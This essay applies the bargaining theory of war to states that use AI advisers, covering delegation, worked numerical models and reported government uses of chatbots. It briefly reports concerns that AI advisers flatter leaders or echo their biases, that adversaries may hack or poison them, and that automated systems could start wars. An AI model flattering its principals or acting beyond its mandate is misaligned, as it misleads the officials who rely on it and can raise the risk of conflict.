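# Bargaining and conflict among states that rely on AI advisers

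## AI advisers and the bargaining theory of war

States settle most of their disputes by negotiation, and the officials who negotiate have always relied on advice such as intelligence estimates, legal opinions and drafts of the next offer. An AI adviser is an AI system that supplies some of this advice, giving a government analysis, forecasts, options or recommendations on its dealings with other states. The principal is the state or leader the system works for. Delegation, meaning how much of a decision the principal hands over, and the bargaining theory of war are both useful for analyzing how such systems affect diplomacy. Political scientists developed the bargaining theory largely in the 1990s to explain why states sometimes fight when they could have struck a deal.

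### Degrees of delegation

An AI system can inform a state, recommend a course to it, negotiate for it within a mandate, or act for it. Suppose two neighbouring states dispute a fishing ground. The system informs if one state's foreign ministry asks it to summarise every offer the other side has made in ten years and estimate how likely the other delegation is to walk out. It recommends if it also compares five possible replies and ranks a quota of 12,000 tonnes first. It negotiates within a mandate if the ministry lets it exchange messages with the other delegation and agree to any quota between 10,000 and 13,000 tonnes. It acts if the ministry connects it to satellite images and the port registry so that it suspends the neighbour's landing licences whenever trawlers cross the line, and officials learn of the suspension afterwards. The Soviet "dead hand", an automated arrangement for launching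 nuclear weapons, is a far more dangerous example of a system that acts. *Algorithmic Stability*, a study of crisis games by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, mentions it.

This scale measures who takes the last step, but it is a poor guide to who determines the result, because a system that only makes recommendations can still determine it.

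An AI adviser can influence a minister's decision most obviously when time is short. A minister who receives a recommendation at 2.40 for a reply due at 3.00 has no time to commission a second opinion, and must in practice either use the system's draft or send nothing. Framing matters even when there is plenty of time, because someone has to cut hundreds of possible replies down to a handful, put them in order, and describe each by its chance of success or its chance of failure. In the CSIS games, held in 2023, 29 players with at least ten years of experience in national security each responded to the opening of a crisis by picking three options from a menu of 24. The organisers had approved the menu beforehand so that they could compare the answers statistically. The players chose freely, but only from that menu. An AI adviser that writes a minister's list of options can limit the minister's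 choice in the same way.

Officials also have an incentive to defer to the system, because they will have to justify a mistake made by overruling it but can excuse one made by following it. Automation bias, people's habit of following a machine's recommendation despite evidence that should have led them to reject it, makes deference more likely still.

CSIS think it unlikely that any senior leader would hand all decisions in a crisis to an algorithm. This may well be right, but we can know that a human decides without knowing how much they have delegated. A more useful test is whether the state would have acted differently if the same leader had received different output from the system. By this test, a system with a mandate to settle anywhere between 10,000 and 10,200 tonnes has very little influence, while one that only provides information may have a great deal if its estimate of the neighbour's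 intentions is the only one available and nobody in the ministry can check it.

### The puzzle and the bargaining range

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that an explanation of war has to show why the two sides could not reach a settlement without fighting. Fighting destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would have been better off agreeing at the start to whatever settlement the war eventually produces. Many scholars used to think that a war needed no special explanation if its leaders expected to gain more than they lost, but that expectation does not explain why they could not reach such an agreement.

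His argument rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, and a division gives x to A and 1 − x to B. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. War costs A cA and B cB, in the same units as the prize. Because these costs are relative to the stakes, a war over something of little value has high costs in this sense even if few people die. A's expected value from war is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA, or p − cA. B's is 1 − p − cB.

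A prefers a peaceful share x to war if x is greater than p − cA. B prefers it if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB, which means x is less than p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer peace for every x between p − cA and p + cB, which is called the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, so the range exists as long as war has any cost.

Now put in numbers. Suppose that A would win with probability 0.6 and that war costs each side 0.1. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. Together they expect 0.8 from a prize worth 1, and the missing 0.2 is what the fighting burns. Any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 beats war for both of them:

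| A's share | B's share | A's gain over war | B's gain over war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

At each end of the range, one side is indifferent between the deal and war, and anywhere in between, both sides strictly prefer the deal. They still disagree sharply about where in the range to settle, and this disagreement causes much of the trouble.

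Raising A's chance of victory to 0.8 moves the range to 0.7–0.9 without narrowing it. In *Paradigm Shift*, a survey of the theory, Lake and Wan (2025) make the general point that power affects who gets more from a settlement, but not how likely war is. This conflicts with the common intuition that a state goes to war because it is strong.

The result depends on three assumptions. There must be a true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently. The leaders must not enjoy gambling for its own sake. Fearon compares a leader who does to a compulsive gambler, and allows that Hitler may have been one. Finally, the prize must be divisible.

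### Why the deal can fail

If a range of good deals always exists, war happens only when something stops the two sides from finding or keeping one. The usual explanations in the literature are private information, commitment problems and indivisible stakes.

Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not. It can keep both sides from seeing the bargaining range. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.8 while B puts A's chance at 0.4. A will then insist on at least 0.7, and B will concede at most 0.5. In general, the two positions stop overlapping once the estimates differ by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, here 0.2.

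A gap of this kind only partly explains war, though, because the two governments could share what they know. Fearon completes the explanation by adding that each has a motive to misrepresent it. Suppose both agree that A would win with probability 0.6, but A cannot tell whether war would cost B 0.1 or 0.3. A demand of 0.7 is safe, because B accepts it in either case. B accepts a demand of 0.9 only if its cost is 0.3, and otherwise goes to war, which A values at 0.5. If A thinks the high cost has a probability of 0.6, the larger demand is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, more than the safe 0.7, so A rationally accepts a 40 per cent risk of war. If B's cost is 0.1, it would like to say so, but it would say the same if its cost were 0.3, so A learns nothing from the claim. To be believed, B has to do something a less determined state would avoid, such as mobilising troops, which itself risks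 war.

Fearon's example is the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. His estimate was better founded, because Japanese intelligence on Russian forces in the region was far superior and few outsiders knew how much the Japanese army had improved. Russia rejected Japan's repeated offers of compromise. Telling the Russians how strong Japan was would have been useless, because they had no reason to believe it, and explaining the plan of attack would have ruined it.

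Bargaining can also fail because of a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a deal to war but foresee that one of them will later have reason to break it. Johnson (2026), in *How Is Going to War Like Buying a Car?*, an introduction to the theory for military officers, notes that his analogy fails here because courts enforce a signed contract for a used car, while no court has comparable power over states. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad, in large part because the Finns expected him to use the islands to press for more. The same problem arises when one state is growing stronger and cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength later.

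An advantage in striking first also creates a commitment problem. In the running example, suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does. A will leave B alone only if A's share is at least 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65, and B will leave A alone only if A's share is at most 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55. No division satisfies both conditions. There are still deals that both would prefer to war, but each side would be tempted to sign one and then attack. Fearon doubts that this alone has caused many wars. He thinks it more likely that such advantages narrow the range of deals both sides would keep, which makes the other problems harder to solve.

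Indivisible stakes are prizes that states cannot divide, such as a throne or a holy site. If the only possible shares are 0 and 1, neither falls within the bargaining range of 0.5 to 0.7. Fearon accepts the logic but finds the cases unconvincing, since states can usually compensate each other or trade one issue against another. Johnson gives the example of the Sinai, where the dispute seemed to be simply about who held the land until the Camp David talks separated Egypt's claim to sovereignty from Israel's need for a buffer zone.

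Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, went further and argued that indivisibility is not a separate reason for war. Two states can allocate even an indivisible prize by a lottery that A wins with probability 0.6. The lottery is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, which is better than war for both because each avoids the 0.1 it would lose by fighting. But the loser of the lottery may refuse to hand over the prize, which is a commitment problem. Powell's argument seems right, and it leaves two basic reasons for war. Indivisibility is still a useful label for disputes in which leaders say they cannot compromise.

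### Leaders who are not unitary or fully rational

The main objection to bargaining theory is that it treats each state as a single mind that calculates well. Lake (2010), in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, tested the theory on the Iraq War of 2003 and found it inadequate. In his account, Washington and Baghdad lacked information about each other because each had formed "self-deluding beliefs and expectations". Saddam Hussein was also trying to signal to several audiences at once. Domestic interest groups contributed to the war, as did the costs of governing Iraq afterwards, which the theory ignores. Lake concluded that the field needed a behavioural theory of war. Fifteen years later, in an essay much more favourable to the theory, Lake and Wan still name the rationality of decision-makers as its major challenge.

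A leader whose interests differ from the country's may prefer war to any settlement the other side would offer. If A's leader personally bears none of the cost of war and expects a gain in standing at home worth 0.15, war is worth 0.75 to the leader. That is more than the most B would concede, 0.7, but war is still worth only 0.5 to the country as a whole.

The usual reply is that the model is a baseline. Fearon argued that nobody can say how much irrationality or domestic politics matter without first working out what would happen in their absence, and he did not claim that they matter less than rational causes. Anyone who blames a war on a deluded leader or a warlike faction still has to show how the delusion or the faction eliminated the bargaining range, or kept the two sides from settling within it. He thought this exercise might show that some irrational causes matter more than we had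 thought. Fully rational leaders should sometimes become less confident of winning when an opponent refuses to back down, but he knew of no clear case of leaders reasoning this way in a crisis.

The reply works as a defence of the method, but it does not make the model a forecasting tool. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why one particular crisis ended in war is close to explaining why a coin came up heads. An account of AI advice built on the same theory can at most show which way the advice shifts the odds of war. Any such account also has to relax, from the start, the assumption that critics attack most often, that a state acts as a single mind, because it has to include both a leader and an adviser.

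### Where an AI adviser enters

Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, found that military AI could affect every part of the simplest version of the model: the chance of winning, the costs, the demands and the uncertainty. He thought the net effect was indeterminate. An AI adviser does not fight, so it has less direct influence on the chance of winning and the costs. It can still change what its principal believes, demands and can promise, and how fast everything happens.

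AI advisers can most obviously affect bargaining through their estimates. If each side's adviser brings its government closer to the true 0.6, the two governments disagree less and can more easily find the bargaining range. But if A's adviser reports 0.85 while B holds to 0.6, A will demand at least 0.75 and B will concede at most 0.7. Better estimates do not guarantee peace. Powell points to Britain in 1939, which moved towards war as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted, because it was unwilling to grant it. An informed adviser does not always help its own side either. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) contains a proof that in some games a defender does worse with an informed AI than without one.

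An adviser's recommendations reflect its goals, meaning whatever its rankings in effect favour. When a system ranks a settlement above or below a war, the ranking implies some weight on the deaths, whether or not an official chose that weight, even though Lindsay holds that AI cannot judge what is worth killing and dying for. If A's adviser leaves out the cost of war altogether, it values war at 0.6 instead of 0.5 and advises against every deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.6, which is half the bargaining range. The menu of options can do as much damage. Suppose it offers A's leader three options: accept 0.45, demand 0.75, or fight. Accepting 0.45 is worse for A than war, and conceding 0.75 is worse for B than war. A rational leader who is free to choose among these options still ends up fighting, because the menu leaves out every deal that both states prefer to war.

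AI systems further up the scale of delegation can bind their principals. A principal who cannot credibly promise to keep a deal might delegate its enforcement to a system that officials cannot easily override. Such a system can also make threats credible, but this can lead to war if the two sides commit to incompatible demands. If A's system will accept no less than 0.65 of the prize and B's will concede no more than 0.55, the two states fight even though there were many ways to divide the prize peacefully.

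A government that can assess a warning and order an attack within minutes gains more from striking first and loses more from waiting, which is how the bargaining range closed in the example above. Speed also leaves less time to clear up misunderstandings. Some players in the CSIS games wanted to send more surveillance forces into the region but worried that the rival's automated warning systems could not distinguish a show of resolve from deliberate escalation. They counted on direct contact between the two governments to correct any such mistake, which takes time. Officials also need time to question a recommendation, so the same AI system, with the same formal role, has more influence over the decision in a faster crisis.

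## What governments are known to do with AI advice

Governments have disclosed using AI systems mostly to inform officials and sometimes to draft text for them. None of the governments discussed here has said that it lets an AI system negotiate with another state. The evidence comes from officials' descriptions of their own habits, a few published documents, and press reports, some of which go further than their sources support.

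### Foreign ministers and negotiators

Singapore offers the best-documented case in diplomacy. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, built himself an AI assistant on a low-cost computer, using open-source software called NanoClaw, and published the design on GitHub. Raja Mohan, in *AI is changing national security bureaucracy*, describes how the assistant connects to the minister's communication channels, takes in voice notes and images, and schedules tasks. It also extracts facts and stores them in a knowledge graph, a database of how people, events and statements are related, so that it can retrieve them months later. Balakrishnan calls it an invaluable research assistant and says he does not dare switch it off.

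The published design shows what the software can do, but the minister's own account is our only evidence of how he uses it. He says the system gives him information and schedules tasks. Scheduling a task is a small way of acting for him, but it doesn't commit Singapore to anything.

A Bloomberg Opinion column carried by Mint quotes Balakrishnan as saying, "You can delegate work, but you cannot delegate accountability." He is right about who takes the blame, since Singapore's parliament will question the minister and not his software, but this leaves open how much influence the software has. Suppose the assistant retrieves three of a neighbour's past statements on a dispute and misses a fourth, in which the neighbour hinted at a concession. The minister is fully accountable for the position he then takes, even though the software selected the statements he based it on.

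Kirill Dmitriev, an envoy of Vladimir Putin and one of the Kremlin's main channels to American negotiators, has described a use of AI that is closer to recommending. He told a Moscow conference on 27 November 2026 that AI certainly helps to prepare for negotiations. According to TASS's *AI assists in preparing for talks*, he said one can ask a system what a diplomatic agreement might look like, then ask how the text could better reflect Russia's position and address its concerns. Glas Srpske's *Dmitrijev* (2026) reports that he also said nobody can rely on neural networks alone and a person must always check the result.

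Dmitriev's two prompts don't include a question about what the other side would accept. In the running example, both states prefer any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war. Suppose the first draft gives A 0.6. Each request to make it reflect A's position better would probably raise that share, and if it rose above 0.7, B would rather fight. A careful negotiator would add that question, and Dmitriev may well do so, but he did not mention it.

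Kirill Dmitriev, Putin's envoy, did not say whether he had used AI in the talks on Ukraine, according to Gândul's *Emisarul de pace al lui Putin, Kirill Dmitriev, mizează pe inteligența artificială*. The Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна nevertheless inferred that Putin's side had, under the headline *У Путіна зізналися, що користуються ШІ для підготовки до переговорів з Україною* ("Putin's side admitted using AI to prepare for talks with Ukraine"). Neither article connects an AI system to the 28-point American peace plan of November 2025, though the inference is tempting because Dmitriev reportedly helped shape the plan and Reuters reported that Russians had drafted the document it was based on.

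It is also unclear which model he meant. He praised Russian models, but АПН's *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026) notes that he had recently described talking about Russia with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Putin's spokesman said in November 2025 that the president does not use AI in his work. According to РБК's *Кремль сообщил, что ИИ используют в «обеспечении деятельности президента»*, the spokesman said presidential staff use it, for example, to sort the questions that citizens send in for Putin's annual call-in programme.

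Other disclosed uses are more routine. The US State Department uses AI to translate and summarise documents, according to the column in Mint. The column also describes the United Nations' use of a platform called Remesh in Libya's peace process in late 2020 to gather and analyse the views of thousands of citizens. Remesh worked on basic mobile phones and supported local dialects, so it could reach people whom ordinary consultations might have missed. The mediator used it to learn what Libyans thought, but the delegates still had to agree on terms. Ukraine's foreign ministry unveiled an AI-generated spokesperson in May 2024, which E-International Relations' *The Dangers of AI Hype* (2025) describes as a way to save time and resources. The spokesperson talks to the public and does not advise the government.

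The United Arab Emirates has made the most ambitious formal commitment. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026. The system would analyse decisions as ministers made them and give technical advice. The announcement is evidence only of a plan, and it did not single out foreign policy or show that any minister would act on the system's analysis or advice.

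### A president's question about Venezuela

The consultation closest to a decision on the use of force took place in the Oval Office in December 2025. In October 2026, TIME reported that Donald Trump had spent hours questioning Grok during a private meeting with Musk, and had asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok reportedly described Maduro as a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator whose fall many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. American forces seized him on 3 January 2026, and some Venezuelans did celebrate in the streets. Officials said Trump came away thinking that Grok was "ingenious". The account of the exchange comes from one unnamed official who was present. Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026) notes that TIME printed no response to this account from the White House,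 Musk or xAI.

If the official is right, Grok informed the president. Antena 3's *Înainte de capturarea lui Nicolas Maduro, Donald Trump l-ar fi întrebat* notes that TIME's report does not say the chatbot recommended capturing Maduro. The Iranian daily Tehran Times nevertheless wrote in *Time magazine exposes recklessness at the heart of Trump’s warmongering* that Grok's forecast prompted Trump to order the raid.

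The order of events makes this doubtful. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Capture de Maduro* (2026) reports that by 15 October 2025 Trump had publicly confirmed authorising covert CIA operations in Venezuela, though he would not say whether they aimed to remove Maduro. Around that time, American forces were increasing their attacks on boats that Washington linked to drug trafficking, and Trump had raised the possibility of strikes on land. The policy of using force against Venezuela therefore predated the conversation. Grok's answer could still have strengthened his resolve or affected the timing.

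The forecast was also not very impressive. "Many Venezuelans would celebrate" comes true even if only a small minority of the country does so, and almost any newspaper reader could have predicted it because the ruler was unpopular. The president learned nothing from it about the chance that the raid would fail or who would govern afterwards. Such a forecast can still affect bargaining, because a leader who expects cheering crowds may conclude that using force will be easy and reject deals that are better than war.

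### Military staffs and their suppliers

Armed forces use AI more heavily than foreign ministries do, mostly for work close to the fighting, such as informing commanders once a war has started. The US programme Project Maven began in 2017 to recognise and classify targets in masses of surveillance data, and its successor became central to NATO's intelligence work, according to *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a Harvard study group's report (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025). Ukraine used software from the American company Palantir to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence, which helped it strike Russian positions during the liberation of Kherson.

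There is less public evidence about language models in planning. Mishra and colleagues report that researchers at Xi'an Technological University used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations autonomously. This university experiment shows that Chinese researchers are interested, but it is poor evidence of how Chinese commanders plan. On the American side, the study group treats systems for predicting military engagements and their outcomes as hypothetical, though it thinks prototypes can already be used in war games.

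Antena 3 reports that in June 2026 the head of the Pentagon's AI office said the department had used Grok during the war against Iran to support deploying forces and selecting targets. "Support" could mean summarising a list of targets or ranking one, so the use falls somewhere between informing and recommending. The statement is about how the United States fought the war, and it isn't evidence of whether AI advice affected the decision to start it.

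Private companies supply most of these systems, and many have relaxed their restrictions on military use. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) records that OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, while keeping a ban on developing weapons, and that Google removed its promises about weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Meta opened its Llama models to US national security agencies, although its general terms still prohibited military use. In November 2024, Palantir and Anthropic offered Anthropic's Claude models to American defence and intelligence agencies, and Palantir promised that they would improve intelligence analysis and help officials make decisions. Scale AI advertised a version of Llama for planning operations and understanding an adversary's weaknesses. These claims show what the companies offered, which may differ from how officials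 used the systems.

The remaining terms can still matter a great deal, as a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the Pentagon was already using Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation and operational planning. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

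Under Anthropic's restrictions, an official could still have asked Claude for options in a crisis. But the dispute shows that a supplier can limit how a state uses its AI systems, and that a disagreement over one use can endanger the others. A ministry that relied on a single company could lose AI help with summaries, estimates and drafts all at once, possibly halfway through a negotiation. The Pentagon had alternatives, as its use of Grok against Iran shows, but a smaller state might not.

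Governments may also end up with a shared supplier, a company or model family whose systems advise several of them. Trump and Dmitriev have reportedly talked to Grok, and Singapore has signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The more governments consult the same systems, the more a rival gains by breaking into them. Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert, told a Harvard panel that any AI system making recommendations to a government "will be hacked", and that Russia was already manipulating the data companies use to train their models. Harvard Gazette's *Worried about how AI may affect foreign policy?* (2026) also reports his guess that governments will build their own systems for sensitive negotiations, as Switzerland has begun to do.

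Theft and manipulation would have different effects on bargaining. If B steals A's files and learns that A would settle for 0.5, B can offer only that, which is bad for A but keeps the peace. If B or some third state corrupts A's adviser so that it inflates A's chance of victory, the two may fight.

### Does AI already influence decisions to go to war?

Erskine and Miller argue that AI already influences decisions to go to war, although so far only indirectly, through the intelligence that reaches leaders. They call more direct contributions "imminent and inevitable" and expect them to take two forms. Automated defences could start a war on their own, for instance if underwater or aerial drones from rival states reacted to each other, or if a system retaliated against a cyberattack. Leaders could also consult systems that predict what an adversary will do and recommend a response, but make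 the final decision themselves.

Some argue that governments will inevitably use AI advice when considering war, because people already rely on AI in courts, hospitals and aviation, prediction is what a government wants when it is considering war, and no state wants to fall behind its rivals. They add that technology companies now have a commercial interest in selling such systems and in describing the competition with China as a race.

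The evidence that AI indirectly influences presidents is fairly good. Maven and Claude have both contributed to intelligence work, which partly shapes a president's view of a rival. Their use doesn't prove influence, though, because several layers of analysts may correct or discard their output before anything reaches the president.

The best example of direct influence is President Trump's question about Maduro, which became public months after Erskine and Miller's article appeared. The president asked a commercial chatbot about a possible military operation during a private meeting with the owner of the company that made it, and no analyst is reported to have checked the answer. This looks quite different from the decision-support systems Erskine and Miller describe. If leaders come to consult AI mainly in this way, rules for official decision-support systems will not cover much of the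 AI use that matters.

"Inevitable" still seems too strong, and Erskine and Miller write that their proposal "remains speculative". Hospitals can compare a diagnostic system with thousands of known outcomes. Erskine and Miller also cite a tool that contractors working with US special forces built to predict Taliban attacks, which were common enough to test it against. Wars between states are so rare that nobody can check how well an adviser predicts them. Competition may push governments to adopt untested systems anyway, and this is a better argument for their conclusion than the comparison with medicine.

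There is little sign of the first route, in which a machine starts the war, and none of the cases here involves it. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

### Advice that agrees with the leader

Erskine and Miller worry that leaders will mistake fluent text for reasoned judgement and defer to it. Experiments discussed later in this report examine this tendency directly. Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist who studies how leaders judge their adversaries, warns in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (2026) that AI may instead follow leaders' thinking, amplifying their biases by repeating their own assumptions to them as if they were objective analysis.

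The known cases suggest several ways this could happen. Balakrishnan's assistant draws on transcripts and speeches, especially his own, so if he asks about a dispute, it may return what he said about it last year. In his second prompt, Dmitriev asked for a text closer to a position that Russia already holds. Some systems also flatter their users. Schneier listed overconfidence and obsequiousness among the faults of current AI, and blamed the companies' choices rather than the technology itself.

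South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, has borrowed a chatbot's authority to answer critics. They had said that inviting officials from two investigative bodies to a cabinet meeting could undermine the bodies' independence. Lee replied on social media that he had checked with Google's Gemini, and the reply caused its own outcry, according to the Business Times' *AI won’t replace the president. It might govern our decisions*. This was a domestic argument, but a leader could cite a chatbot in the same way to a cabinet that doubted the case for a war.

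Human advisers also tell leaders what they want to hear, often because their careers depend on it. A chatbot has no career to protect, and a leader can privately ask it for the case against a plan without exposing an official to blame. The risk Yarhi-Milo describes is real, but whether AI makes it worse depends on which advisers it replaces and what the leader asks. The Maduro case does not settle this, because Grok's answer was broadly accurate as well as convenient for anyone who favoured the raid.

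### What outsiders cannot observe

Governments keep their deliberations in a crisis secret, so the public hears mostly about uses that officials are happy to describe. Balakrishnan was showing off something he had built, and Dmitriev was speaking at a conference devoted to AI. A minister who walked out of talks because of a bad machine estimate would have good reason to keep quiet about it. Denials, such as the Kremlin's statement that Putin does not use AI, are also hard to check.

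Even a complete list of uses would not show whether the advice made a difference. No public case involving two states shows what the leader would have done if the AI's output had been different. To judge the effect of Trump's conversation with Grok, a historian would need the text of the exchange, the military plans as they stood the day before, and testimony about what changed afterwards. For Dmitriev, the successive drafts of an agreement and the prompts that produced them would help. These records might still be ambiguous, because leaders often ask for advice after they have made up their minds.

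AI's influence would be even harder to trace further down a bureaucracy. If an analyst uses AI to summarise 400 intercepted messages and the summary leaves out the one in which the other side hints at a compromise, the minister may reject a deal without anyone in the room knowing that AI played a part.

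## Models of accurate advice held by one side

Using a model, a theorist can change only what one side knows, hold everything else in a crisis fixed, and work out what a leader would have done without AI advice. Public cases do not show this. Private information is one of the main explanations of war, and a better-informed state does fight less if it would otherwise have gambled on war. But accurate advice can also lead a cautious state to take a gamble it would have avoided.

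### A safe demand and a risky one

In the running example, war is worth 0.5 to A, and A cannot tell whether war would cost B 0.1 (a tough B) or 0.3 (a weak B). A makes one take-it-or-leave-it demand. Both types would accept a demand of 0.7, but only a weak B would accept 0.9. A has no reason to demand 0.8, because a tough B would refuse it and a weak B would accept 0.9.

Let q be the probability that B is tough. The larger demand is worth 0.9 if B is weak and 0.5 if B is tough, so A expects

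0.9(1 − q) + 0.5q = 0.9 − 0.4q.

This is more than 0.7 whenever q is below one half, so A gambles if B is more likely to be weak than tough, and the chance of war is then q. If q is above one half, A makes the safe demand and there is no war, even though A still doesn't know B's type.

### Adding an adviser that is right 80 per cent of the time

Suppose A now has an AI adviser that reports whether B is "tough" or "weak" and is right 80 per cent of the time about each type. A knows how accurate the adviser is, and for now B can do nothing about the adviser.

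Suppose first that q is 0.4. Without the adviser, A demands 0.9 and has a 40 per cent chance of war. The adviser reports "weak" correctly with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and wrongly with probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. After a report of "weak", A puts the probability of a tough B at 0.08/0.56, or about 0.14, and demands 0.9. After a report of "tough", the probability is 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73, and A demands 0.7. War now happens only if B is tough and the adviser reports "weak", so the chance of war falls from 40 to 8 per cent.

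If q is 0.6, A makes the safe demand without the adviser and never fights. With the adviser, A hears "weak" correctly with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and wrongly with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. After that report, B is tough with probability 0.12/0.44, or about 0.27, which is low enough for A to demand 0.9. The chance of war therefore rises from zero to 12 per cent. A is still right to use the adviser, because its expected payoff rises from 0.70 to 0.56 × 0.7 + 0.32 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.74.

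| Probability that B is tough | A's adviser | Chance of war | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | None | 40% | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 80% accurate | 8% | 0.78 | 0.204 |
| 0.6 | None | 0% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 80% accurate | 12% | 0.74 | 0.236 |

These numbers are an illustration based on the standard model, not a published estimate of how AI advice affects real crises. When q is 0.6, the adviser lowers B's average payoff by 0.064. A gains 0.04 of that, and occasional wars destroy the other 0.024. A would be pleased with the adviser if it judged it by its own average results.

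Among advisers that A follows, a more accurate one is always safer, but it may not be safer than having no adviser. With q at 0.6, A ignores any adviser that is right less than 60 per cent of the time. Just above that level, A starts to act on the reports, and the chance of war jumps from zero to 24 per cent, its highest level. The chance then falls steadily as accuracy rises, reaching zero when the adviser is always right.

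If every value of q were equally common, an 80 per cent accurate adviser would lower the average chance of war from 12.5 to 8 per cent. But a government faces particular rivals, and with some of them an adviser raises the chance of war. A state that has kept the peace with a rival for decades by assuming it was tough is probably in that situation.

The single take-it-or-leave-it demand is unrealistic, since negotiators can usually make a smaller demand after a refusal. Allowing a second demand would avert some of the wars in the example, but it would also give a weak B a reason to refuse the first, in the hope that A would mistake it for a tough B.

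### Published models of intelligence and war

Arena and Wolford (2012) reached a similar conclusion in a model where a state chooses how heavily to arm and how much intelligence to gather about its opponent's strength, with more gathering producing a more accurate report. They found that a state can rationally choose a level of gathering at which some reports make war more likely than if it had gathered none. Fey (2015), in *Learning to Fight*, showed that this can happen even when the state does not choose between arms and intelligence and simply updates its beliefs correctly.

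In Fey's model, a state does not know its chance of winning a war and initially treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It then receives one piece of news, perhaps from a skirmish or a spy, which is more likely to be good the stronger the state really is. Suppose war costs each side 0.1, as in the running example. Without news, the state demands 0.9, and the chance of war is as high as 80 per cent because the state knows almost nothing. After bad news, it demands only 0.7, yet the chance of war rises to 84 per cent because the opponent is now more likely to be strong enough to refuse even the smaller demand.

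After good news, the chance of war falls to about 67 per cent. The two kinds of news are equally likely, so on average the risk falls from 80 to about 76 per cent. With these costs, Fey's result is weaker than it first sounds, because one of the two possible reports raises the risk but having a source of reports lowers it on average. In the adviser example with q at 0.6, the average risk rises, because without the adviser A would have made a demand that every type of B accepts.

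Fey found that bad news raises the risk of war whenever the combined costs of war are less than a quarter of the prize. When the costs exceed three quarters of the prize, good news can raise the risk instead. The risk vanishes as information becomes complete, but a state may have to learn a great deal first. For some values of the costs and the true balance of power, a state is almost certain to receive news that raises the risk, even after many reports. Fey thought this might explain why empirical studies disagree about whether battles help end wars by revealing who is stronger.

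### How the other side responds

So far B has done nothing about A's adviser, although a weak B has a strong reason to. With q at 0.6 and no adviser, a weak B always gets 0.3 of the prize. Once A has the adviser, a weak B gets 0.3 only when the adviser mistakes it for a tough one and 0.1 otherwise, for an average of 0.14. It would therefore give up as much as 0.16 of the prize to avoid being identified as weak. A tough B gets 0.3 with or without the adviser.

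A weak B might conceal its weakness by learning to imitate a tough B so well that the adviser calls either one "tough" 80 per cent of the time. A then learns nothing from the reports and, if it realises this, acts as it did without them. Concealment then restores peace if q is 0.6, and the 40 per cent chance of war if q is 0.4. A weak B could instead spend the 0.16 on shelters and stockpiles that cut its cost of war to 0.1, making it a tough B that A cannot profitably threaten.

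Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War*, showed that states may hide how heavily they have armed from each other even though this risks war. In their model, neither side has private information until the two sides choose their forces, so the states create the uncertainty themselves. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, notes that soldiers and leaders have found many easy ways to prove what their forces can do. A state that does not use them may therefore prefer secrecy. Lindsay points out that a weapon that depends on surprise loses much of its value once the enemy knows about it and can prepare, and he expects the same of many military uses of AI.

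B may also not know how good A's adviser is. Game theorists have studied this problem by modelling a weak state that may secretly be building a nuclear bomb and a strong state that must decide whether to attack based on an unreliable intelligence report. In *Attacking the Unknown Weapons of a Potential Bomb Builder*, Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser assumed that both states know how accurate the intelligence is. They found that the strong state is keener to attack when its intelligence is less accurate, and that highly accurate intelligence restrains it. Even so, the strong state sometimes attacks after its intelligence has correctly reported that there is no bomb.

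In *Attacking a nuclear facility*, Ma and Biran (2023) changed one assumption, so that only the strong state knows how accurate its intelligence is. The weak state then no longer necessarily benefits when the intelligence improves. But its beliefs about the intelligence matter a great deal, and both sides behave less aggressively when the weak state thinks the intelligence is good.

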